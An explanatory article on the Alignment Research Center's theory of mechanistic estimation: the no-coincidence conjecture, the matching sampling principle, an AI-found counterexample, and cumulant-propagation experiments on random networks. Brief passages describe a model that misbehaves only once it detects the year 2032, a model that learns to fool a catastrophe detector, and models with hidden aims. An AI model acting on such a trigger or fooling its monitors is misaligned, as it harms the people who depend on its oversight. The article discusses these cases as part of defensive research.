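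One reader of ARC's post argued that nobody could prove a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be a family of circuits that have the property but lack short explanations, and the proof that they have the property could serve as the explanation for each circuit. ARC replied that this rules out only explicit counterexamples. Someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without being able to identify that circuit.

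ARC has proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. The setting is a random graph with three groups of n points, in which each possible link between different groups is present with probability about 1/√n. The number of triangles averages around n^1.5 and typically varies by about n^0.75. A graph with many more than n^1.75 triangles is so improbable that we would expect none among all possible graphs. ARC showed that every such graph has an explanation a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of links, which is not enough time to count the triangles directly. Random graphs almost never have an acceptable explanation. ARC decided that this setting was too simple to be a good test of the principle and moved on to circuits.

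In 2025 ARC shifted its main focus from the no-coincidence conjecture to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) explains. An AI system has already refuted one of the conjectures from this newer work, a strengthened form of the matching sampling principle, as *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December. This suggests that AI systems could also make progress on the no-coincidence conjecture.

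### A version for neural networks

ARC cares about reversible circuits mainly as a stand-in for neural networks. A trained network predicts far better than one with random weights, and the no-coincidence principle is ARC's reason for believing that this has a full explanation. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the random circuits.

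The calculation for circuits works because a random circuit's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide, deep networks with suitably scaled random weights also behave this way, but only if the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard normal input. They use an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

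ReLU fails the second condition, since its average is about 0.4. Suppose a neuron's values on two different inputs have a correlation of 0.5. In the next three layers, ReLU raises the correlation to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74. The correlation keeps approaching 1, so a very deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting the average from ReLU reverses this, and the correlation falls toward zero, reaching 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 in the same three layers. The S-shaped function tanh already has an average of zero.

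Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no setting of the inputs makes all n outputs negative. As stated, this property isn't rare. Each of the 2^n settings makes all the outputs negative with probability 2^(−n), so if these events are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property. No verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. One easy fix is to use the property that no setting makes the first half of the outputs all negative, which would have probability about e^(−2^(n/2)).

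Reversible circuits also have a technical advantage, because their outputs are known to be exponentially close to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show only polynomial closeness for networks of practical width, and exponential closeness might require exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Structure hidden by cryptography

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing to an efficient observer beyond what the program does. They call this indistinguishability obfuscation. A circuit rewritten this way might have property P for a simple reason that nobody who inspects it could find.

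This doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that an explanation exists. Whoever rewrote the circuit could supply the original circuit, an explanation for it, and the random choices used in the rewriting. The verifier could then repeat the rewriting and check that it produces the same circuit. It is hard to find the explanation without this help. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes the group's answer, which is to watch a network's training and record each structure as it forms.

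Some facts about a circuit may have no short proof, even for the person who built it. Suppose a scrambling function turns n bits into 3n bits, and a target of 3n bits is picked at random. The function can reach at most 2^n of the 2^(3n) possible targets, so it almost certainly can't reach this one. The construction that turned D into a reversible circuit also works here, and gives a circuit that has property P exactly when the function can't reach the target. The counting argument is a good explanation for why this circuit almost certainly has P, and the verifier can accept that explanation without a proof.

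But a dishonest person could exploit this by choosing an input first, using its output as the target, and submitting the resulting circuit with the same counting argument. Unless there are short proofs that targets are unreachable, the verifier has to accept some circuits whose targets are reachable. The conjecture allows this because its 1% limit applies only to random circuits, not to circuits built to deceive the verifier.

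### Long explanations and pure chance

A critic in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers the general principle almost certainly false. Logicians have shown that even the shortest proofs of some fairly short statements are astronomically long. ARC answered that a heuristic argument can count as a reason and that the verifier doesn't have to treat π as a proof. The critic replied that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have similar limitations. On this view, most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program, and the principle seems to work only because mathematicians study unusually orderly objects.

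Jacob Hilton of ARC responds by counting statements. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten of them should occur by chance and need no explanation. The principle applies only to coincidences too improbable for the number of available statements to account for. This limit serves the same purpose as Gowers's restriction to natural statements, but doesn't rely on mathematical taste. It also explains why ARC chose a property whose probability of occurring by chance is as low as e^(−2^n).

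Many apparent counterexamples are also not coincidences in the relevant sense. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in an answer published by Edge, said he believed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that this can't be proved. There may well be no proof, but there is a good heuristic argument. If the digits of large powers of two behave randomly, the expected number of exceptions with more than 20 digits is on the order of 10⁻²⁰, so it is no surprise that the statement is true. The same goes for Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which another reader suggested might be true by coincidence. A random model of the primes predicts how many ways each large even number can be written as such a sum, and Gowers notes that the tables agree with it remarkably well.

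Hilton's reply works well against coincidences that are true by chance, but it doesn't show that every surprising structure has a short description that is also quick to check. For example, the weights of AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games by playing against itself, can be reproduced from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That is a very short explanation of the weights, but checking it would mean repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that an explanation might need to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

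The precise conjecture could also be true without supporting the principle behind it. ARC concedes that a verifier might accept explanations that don't point to any recognisable structure, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. A researcher who helped to present the conjecture says many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate. He said that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

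## How does analysing a computation differ from sampling it?

Sampling runs a computation on randomly chosen inputs and assumes that all the other inputs behave similarly. Analysis has to work out the average output from the structure of the computation, without that assumption. ARC's central conjecture is that analysis can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, if someone supplies a suitable explanation. ARC also made the stronger conjecture that analysis can always beat sampling by a small margin. In December 2026, ARC reported that an AI system had found a counterexample to a version of this stronger conjecture.

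### Where sampling falls short

Sampling estimates a computation's average output by running it on N independent random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the output divided by N. This holds for any computation, even one that nobody understands or that a hostile programmer wrote, as long as the inputs are random draws from the distribution we care about.

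Sampling does poorly on rare events. Suppose the output is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance is then about p, so the expected squared error from N samples is about p/N. Always answering zero, which *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* calls the "lazy estimator", takes no work and has a squared error of p². Sampling only beats it once N is larger than about 1/p. If p is one in a billion, a million samples will contain no 1s 99.9% of the time, and the sampling estimate will then also be zero.

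An event that rare may still matter, because its probability can rise sharply when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester could put new dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that the other details don't fit. The tester could instead randomise the details, such as the president's name, and hope that the model would treat a tiny fraction of the results as real. Nobody would have to find one of these articles to estimate the probability of misbehaviour. An estimator might discover that three neurons detect different signs that the year is 2032, and that the model misbehaves if all three are active at once.

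Neyman and colleagues want to use such estimates in training. In their scheme, a catastrophe detector labels each of the model's outputs 1 for catastrophic or 0 for harmless. One process adjusts the distribution of test inputs to raise the average label, while another adjusts the model to lower it. Both need to estimate the average label repeatedly, and sampling is far too slow for this when catastrophes are rare. Even with better estimates, a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

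### Three conditions, each one in a million

Knowing a little about the structure can save an enormous amount of work. Suppose the detector outputs 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Sampling the three conditions separately takes about a million runs for each, or 3 million in total.

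Three million runs, a million for each condition, give only a rough estimate. A million runs produce one case of a given condition on average, but there is a 37% chance that they produce none, which makes the estimated product zero. With a hundred million runs for each condition, the typical error of the product would be about 17%, and the total of 300 million runs would still be over three billion times smaller than 10¹⁸.

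The smaller number of runs is enough only if the three conditions are independent. If they actually occur together on one input in a billion, three million runs would almost certainly not include such an input, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. So the evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model and the detector.

### Inductive and deductive estimates

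Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compare analysing and sampling to two ways of finding a definite integral. For example, calculus shows that the average of x² for x between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3, while an estimate from a hundred random values of x has a typical error of 0.03. An exact formula is seldom possible for a neural network, but there might be an approximation that improves quickly, like the first few terms of a series.

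ARC describes the difference as one between inductive and deductive reasoning. Hilton explains that generalising from a large sampled output assumes that whatever made it large is also present for other inputs, without identifying what that is. A deductive estimator, which ARC calls mechanistic, may carry a result over from one input to another only if it has identified the actual reason why the two should agree.

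The rule has a strange consequence. Suppose a function takes n bits, and mean propagation, which follows only the averages through the calculation, estimates its average output as 0. We then run the function on a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would return 1. According to Neyman and colleagues, a mechanistic estimator should return

100/2ⁿ,

which is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ when n is 100. It has the correct output for a hundred inputs and no reason to change the default for the rest.

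The sampler's conclusion is a good one, because if fewer than 97% of inputs gave 1, a hundred random inputs would all give 1 less than 5% of the time. The rule still forbids using this inference in place of a reason. ARC believes that if the function always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why. An estimator given this explanation may return 1.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts the loss of accuracy in such cases because it expects a larger gain on computations with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. An estimator that works from reasons should do much better than sampling there, once it has an explanation of the computation. ARC's Michael Winer adds that training has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. He doesn't extend the rule to facts about the world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help,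 since observation is the only way to learn them.

### Why banning randomness isn't enough

Neyman and colleagues suggest a quick test: an estimator is deductive if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though they add that this is "not entirely correct". Pseudorandom numbers look random but come from a fixed formula.

A program can be inductive without using randomness. We could estimate the average of x² from 0 to 1 using the hundred evenly spaced values 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. This gives 0.333325, which is thousands of times closer to 1/3 than a random sample of the same size would typically be. Methods that spread their points evenly are called quasi-Monte Carlo methods. They are still inductive, because they rely on the points they skip being similar to the points they check.

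Winer's version of the rule, from June 2026, is never to assume that unseen input–output behaviour looks like the behaviour already seen, for any object. He gives four examples of what this forbids:

- concluding that a model's average loss (its error on its training task) is low because it was low on 100 random inputs;
- concluding that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 sampled inputs;
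- drawing the same conclusion from 100 samples of a distribution that the estimator had itself worked out mechanistically for an earlier layer;
- building a very complicated object from the model by mechanistic means, running it on 100 samples, and taking the sample average as its true average.

Without the last two, a program could do a little analysis first, then sample as before, and still qualify. They also mean that the estimate from 3 million runs isn't fully mechanistic, because the three probabilities are multiplied for a structural reason but each of them comes from sampling.

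A mechanistic estimator may use randomness, though, as Winer shows with an example from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. We want to estimate S, the average of λ(i) for i from 1 to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. The 1,000 values of λ add up to 40, so a sampler divides by 1,000 and returns 0.04, which would be correct if 52% of all the numbers in the range had an even number of prime factors.

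The mechanistic estimator assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its first estimate of S is zero. Checking a number changes only one of the 2³⁰ terms, so the estimator divides the same total by 2³⁰ instead of 1,000 and returns about 0.00000004. It makes no difference whether it checks random numbers or the first thousand.

Here the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate. If the values of λ behave like fair coin flips, S is typically about 0.00003 in size, and so is the estimate's error, while a sample of 1,000 has a typical error of 0.03. In June, Winer described the assumption that the values are unrelated as unproven. The mechanistic estimate requires only the weaker assumption that the sum of the values grows about as slowly as a sum of coin flips. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, as it does for the Möbius function.

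The estimator could have been very inaccurate if the assumption had been wrong. If 52% of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would reveal this after a few thousand checks, but the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 50% until it had covered a large share of the billion numbers. Winer answers that some heuristic argument would then explain the surplus, and that somebody could supply it to the estimator as an explanation.

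He also describes the mechanistic approach as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. The pieces have to be unrelated to one another as well as simple, because a network of neurons can be deceptive even though a single neuron can't. Many of ARC's algorithms combine terms that have no known correlation.

None of this is a definition. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC could confidently classify most cases and had very few borderline ones left, but that nobody outside the group could yet check a case against a formal standard.

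### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general. An architecture M is a program with blanks for its parameters θ, such as a type of neural network before anyone has chosen the weights. Filling in the blanks gives a function M_θ that takes n random bits x and returns a number. M_θ can include the catastrophe detector, in which case its average output is the rate of catastrophe. It can also include a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals.

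As a first attempt, Neyman and colleagues say that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For every setting of θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. The squared error (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² is at most ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

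The estimator may take as much time, and have as much error, as sampling with 1/ε² runs. For example, ε = 0.01 allows the time of about 10,000 runs. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its variance is 1/4, and the estimate has to be within 0.005 of the truth. The same estimator has to work for every setting of the parameters, and the explanation can't change with the tolerance.

Without the word "mechanistic", the requirement would have almost no content, because an estimator could ignore the explanation and still meet the error limit on average by sampling.

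The explanation has to be short partly because ARC hopes to build it during training, alongside the parameters, so working with it shouldn't take much longer than working with the parameters. ARC also thinks a description the size of θ should be enough. If an object's structure took far more space to describe than the object itself, that would be an outrageous coincidence of the kind the no-coincidence principle rules out.

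This first version is flawed because π can contain the answer. If the average output is 0.42, the explanation π could be the number 0.42, and the estimator could copy it. The result would be short, fast and exact, but it wouldn't explain why the average is 0.42.

To fix this, ARC gives the function a further input c, called the context, so that it becomes M_θ(c, x). Someone fixes the explanation first, and only then does a random draw determine c. The estimator has to find the average over x for that particular context, and the error limit becomes an average over contexts:

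E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If the context c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ separate answers, far too many to list in an explanation the size of θ. A good explanation has to contain information about how the function works that is useful for most contexts. Requiring accuracy in every context would be too demanding, because c could be the text of a program that M_θ runs. Since π can't depend on c, the estimator would have to handle the worst possible program with no explanation of it.

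The principle also faces a severe test when M is a universal program, which runs any program given to it as data for up to a million steps. The principle then implies that a single estimator can handle every such program if it has the right explanation, and Neyman and colleagues show that solving this case would solve the others. They also consider a variant with no explanation, in which the program is the random context. As the estimator's computing time grows, it would have to converge on the right answer for every program, because each has some chance of being drawn. They call this claim "arguably bold", since the estimator would probably have to search for the structure on its own.

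### Why ARC believes it

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. A sampler can detect the difference by running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs, whereas a mechanistic estimator would have to find it by analysing the circuit's structure.

The difference can't be an accident. If the outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of one half. So the circuit must have some structure. For example, several gates may reuse the same inputs and so become correlated. Given an explanation that describes this correlation, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

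Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then 1,024 cases, and an average of 0.49 over 1,024 coin flips is not unusual, so the explanation doesn't have to account for it. The explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer.

If there is only time for 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 cases and counts the other 512 as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler that makes 512 random runs. Its squared error is a quarter of the sampler's, which is its smallest advantage in this example. The advantage is larger with much less time, because the default of one half is already far more accurate than a small sample, and with more time, because the estimator approaches the exact answer.

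This is why ARC claims only to match sampling in the general case. Once an explanation has accounted for all the structure, the rest is effectively random, and there may be no clever way to average it. For a cryptographic function, sampling may be about as good as any other method. Neyman and colleagues expect the large gains to come from trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

A reader objected that ARC was comparing its approach with the most basic form of sampling. Importance sampling, for instance, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights the results to compensate. ARC replied that better samplers do better by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator can exploit too. It also gave an argument that is nearly a proof. The sophisticated sampler is itself a computation, with its coin flips as the random input, and its average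 output is the quantity we want. If the matching sampling principle holds for this computation with ε = 1, there is a mechanistic estimate that takes about as long as the sampler and has no more squared error.

So far, experiments haven't confirmed this argument. In tests that Hilton describes on small trained language models, importance sampling estimated the probability of rare outputs better than the best method that used the model's internals, although both beat plain sampling.

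The wider case for the principle comes from the history of science. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the group's executive director, argues that when a simple computational experiment gives a surprising result, people have in essentially every case come to understand it well enough for analysis to agree roughly with experiment. Machine learning is the exception, since nobody can derive from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain type of mathematics problem, though anyone can measure it. The post attributes this to the models' size rather than a difference in kind. That is plausible, but the historical record consists of phenomena that people could study by hand, so it can't show how far the pattern extends.

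### Does the estimator have to check the explanation?

The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to verify that the explanation π is true. Neyman and colleagues think this is acceptable, at least when π comes from a process that monitors the network's training. They imagine a training process that tries a huge number of random parameter settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. A process that monitored the search could record in π that the setting is unusual, but nothing in the final parameters would prove it, so the estimator would have to accept the claim without verifying it.

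Verification would be possible with much more computing time. Suppose each setting of θ gives an unrelated random function on N inputs, and somebody picks the most unusual setting. If θ has |θ| bits, the default guess then has a squared error of about |θ| × Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. A sample of k runs has a squared error of Var/k, so the default guess is at least as accurate until k reaches about N/|θ|. Beyond that point, an estimator with |θ| times the sampler's computing time can run the function on every input. For a network with billions of parameters, this means computing for billions of times longer, which Neyman and colleagues don't expect to be feasible.

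Trusting the explanation makes sense if the people who train a network also produce the explanation and want an accurate answer. Trusting one from someone who wanted a particular result would be much riskier.

### The stronger conjecture and its counterexample

ARC spent about six months of 2026 on a conjecture that would have avoided the word "mechanistic" altogether. It concerned cumulative squared error, which adds up an estimator's squared error as its computing time increases. After k runs, sampling has an expected squared error of Var/k, so its total is

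Var × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. For the total to be finite, the error has to shrink slightly faster than 1/k, and the gain needed is roughly logarithmic. In the example with 1,024 cases, the mechanistic estimator has a total of only about 1/8. Hilton and colleagues conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total.

ARC's researchers wanted a formal substitute for an idea they couldn't define. If every computation had a mechanistic estimator that strictly beat sampling, researchers might find such estimators by searching for any that do. Strictly beating sampling is a purely mathematical property, and AI systems are much better at working with those than with an informal notion that only ARC's researchers can apply.

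The conjecture held in several cases. In one, ARC estimated the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, using methods from *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Another involved multiplying random tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions) and summing the products. ARC also found an estimator for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations that worked even in the worst case.

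During a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample just as ARC was about to release the work. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. The construction uses a long chain of random maps. If two paths through the chain reach the same point, they stay together from then on, so a program that has stored some stretches of path can often skip ahead. ARC decided not to spend time on a full exposition.

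The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up a piece of the problem. ARC's main conjecture, which counts all computation, is very likely false too in ARC's view, though disproving it may require an unproved assumption that some problem is hard to compute. The Lean proof shows that the formal statement is false. ARC's researchers had to judge for themselves whether the counterexample only exploited a loophole in the wording, and they are confident that it reveals a fundamental obstacle.

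Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have been an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have a finite total too but aren't mechanistic. Evenly spaced points, for example, have a finite total for the average of x². A search for estimators that beat sampling could therefore have found non-mechanistic ones. ARC still finds a finite total useful as a target for AI systems on particular problems, and many of its own mechanistic estimators have one.

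The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires estimators that do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues call it a small negative update on the principle and on ARC's overall plans. It is stronger evidence against the hope of a simple formal substitute for the principle, and against the method of building estimates from independent contributions. It is also hard to reconcile with the "bold conjecture" in *Returning to ARC* that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem.

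The work took about a person-year, and ARC now calls it a strategic mistake, even given what it knew at the start. The problem was formal, and it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it. Hilton had forecast in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that AI with superhuman mathematical ability could plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and about a year later he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. Since the counterexample, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work, writing, and infrastructure for using more capable future AI systems.

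## How well do the estimators work on random networks and formulas?

The estimators beat sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights, in some experiments by a factor of about 1,000. Sampling has so far done better on deep, narrow networks. The two perform roughly equally well on random logical formulas, and the estimators do worse than sampling on one common kind of random matrix. ARC studies random systems because training hasn't put any structure into them, so an estimator needs good default assumptions but no explanation of structure.

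### The task

The main results come from a May 2026 paper on random networks by Wu and colleagues. It covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) whose layers all have the same number of neurons, the width n. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. Given the weights, the estimator has to estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

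This is an average over inputs for one particular network. Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes an input and averages over all possible weights. That average wouldn't help here because it is zero for every output, since positive and negative weights are equally likely in the last layer. The task is to estimate how far the given network's average output is from zero.

Sampling reaches a squared error of about ε² with 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total time grows like n²/ε².

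### Which cumulants the program keeps

The program uses cumulant propagation. It tracks joint cumulants of up to K neurons at a time, where the user chooses K. It computes exactly how multiplying by the weights changes these cumulants, and approximates how the nonlinear function changes them.

There the program relies on a property of wide random networks. Each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, so its input is close to normally distributed, and the higher cumulants, which measure the departure from normal, are small. The program writes the nonlinear function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. They are mutually uncorrelated when z is standard normal. For ReLU, the sum begins

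ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

Suppose two neurons have standard normal inputs with covariance c. The covariance of their outputs is then

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

For two different neurons in a network of width 256, c is on the order of 1/16. The first term is then about 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so dropping the later terms causes little error, and even less in wider networks. For a neuron's variance, c = 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341, and making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. The program therefore handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately and more accurately. When K is odd, it also keeps one summary number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the sum of the variances in the layer.

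Both adjustments came from the error analysis. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

Higher cumulants change a neuron's average output. If the input to a ReLU neuron is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the average output is 1.083. A third cumulant of 0.1, which means a slightly longer tail on the right, lowers that average by about 0.004. An error of this size would be too small to notice with a few thousand samples, but it limits the accuracy of any method that tracks only means and covariances.

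### A saving that grows with width

A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has almost 17 million entries. For K of 3 or more, the highest-order table can be written in a compact, factorised form that the program can preserve from layer to layer. This reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer. Leaving out constant factors and the dependence on depth, the costs are:

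| Highest order K | Squared error | Time | Sampling time for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

For a width of 1,000 and a squared error of one millionth, sampling needs about a million runs, each with a million multiplications per layer, or about a trillion multiplications per layer in total. Tracking covariances needs on the order of a billion per layer, a thousand times fewer.

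Wu and colleagues prove that if ε² is at most about 1/n², the factorised program reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the basic program matches sampling.

The theorem holds for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but the researchers expect the proof to extend to it. The tolerance can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random draws of the weights, so it may be larger for a particular network.

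The estimators' main weakness is with deep networks. For a network with L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If that is right, doubling the depth could multiply the squared error by eight when K = 3. The factorised program's running time also grows with the square of the depth.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. To get the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

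At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. The error followed the predicted 1/n^K closely in wide networks, but in narrow ones a higher K sometimes increased it. Two other nonlinear functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

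These comparisons count operations, not seconds. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues think better programming would fix this.

The idea of passing means and covariances through a network goes back to at least 1999. The new work extends it to cumulants of any order, analyzes how the error shrinks with width, and gives evidence that the method can beat sampling.

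### Rare outputs

The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events, which are ARC's main interest. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability, often a very small one. They compared the third-order program with 5,695 random runs, which take about as much computation.

With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The program's typical error was still under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about two in a million. It beat every other method tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

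These events lie in the far tails of a distribution that is close to normal in the middle, and the program's assumptions suit such tails well. The result doesn't show that the program could find a rare failure that training had built into a network, because a trained network's weights are no longer independent random numbers.

### Training without samples

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, runs the network on a few examples, measures its average loss on them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. The cumulant program also estimates average loss, and its estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a training program can adjust the weights to lower the estimate instead.

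Wu and colleagues tried this by training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, each with four hidden layers. The student learned well even though neither network was run on any examples, but ordinary training with about the same computation was slightly more efficient. The researchers suggest that the estimates became less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random. The networks were also very narrow for a method whose error depends on the ratio of depth to width.

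Such training would aim to change what a network learns. If a dangerous event is extremely rare but has a very high loss, ordinary training may never sample it, and so would not teach the network to avoid it. A good estimate of the average loss would include the event even if it never occurred in training. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, argues that good estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch a model that behaves well on every training input but has other aims. The student experiment shows that gradient descent on such an estimate can work, but it included no dangerous event, so it doesn't test either use of the estimates.

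### Networks outside the theorem

Even for random MLPs, nobody knows whether an estimator of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or in narrow networks, where the width stays fixed while the required error keeps shrinking. Sampling works in both cases because more runs always reduce its error. The matching sampling principle implies that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in both cases, which makes them fair tests of the principle.

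The program also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which doesn't exist for photographs and text, where we have only examples. Wu and colleagues mention that Fischer and others earlier trained small networks on images of handwritten digits using the images' means and covariances. That work goes beyond normally distributed inputs but still uses statistics measured on examples. The theorem doesn't cover transformers or other architectures, or weights that are related to one another.

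The largest gap is that the result doesn't cover trained networks. Hilton compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

### Half-spaces, one at a time

ARC has also studied simpler random problems, in which the quantity to estimate is always the average of a product. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* starts with the probability that a random point lies in all of k random half-spaces in n dimensions. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. The same probability is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active.

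ARC's program fits a polynomial after each half-space. In a small example, there are three half-spaces, and the program can use only polynomials of degree 1. The half-spaces' directions c₁, c₂ and c₃ have length 1, and each is 60 degrees from the other two. The point x is standard normal, and c₁·x is how far x lies in the direction c₁.

1. The program starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere.
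2. It multiplies by a function that is 1 in the first half-space and 0 outside. The closest polynomial of degree 1 is 0.5 + 0.399(c₁·x).
3. It multiplies this polynomial by the corresponding function for the second half-space and fits again, which gives 0.330 + 0.199(c₁ + c₂)·x.
4. It multiplies by the function for the third half-space and takes the average, which is 0.330/2 + 0.199 × 0.399 × (1/2 + 1/2), or about 0.244.

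The true probability is 0.25, but assuming that the three events are independent gives 0.125. The terms in c₁ and c₂ account for the difference, because points in the first two half-spaces tend to lie in those directions and so are more likely to be in the third.

For any three half-spaces, the true probability is

1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃)/(4π),

where ρ₁₂ is the cosine of the angle between c₁ and c₂, and likewise for the others. The method gives the same formula with each arcsin ρ replaced by ρ. In a thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, where ρ and arcsin ρ differ by only about 0.02%. With many half-spaces the small errors add up, and the program needs polynomials of higher degree.

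The polynomials are chosen to keep the information about the half-spaces multiplied in so far that is likely to affect the final average once the remaining ones are included. The program treats the remaining half-spaces as random draws from a known distribution, so it can calculate which features of the current function will matter most on average. In 100 dimensions, the linear part of a half-space's function is spread over 100 coefficients. The cubic part has one-sixth the squared size and is spread over about 170,000 coefficients, so each cubic coefficient matters far less. (There is no quadratic part.) ARC calls this method mechanistic L² sketching.

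### Random formulas and permanents

The same method works for random 3-CNF formulas, the kind in the 3-SAT problem. Each clause contributes a factor of 1 if an assignment of the variables makes it true and 0 if not. The average of the product of these factors over all assignments is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

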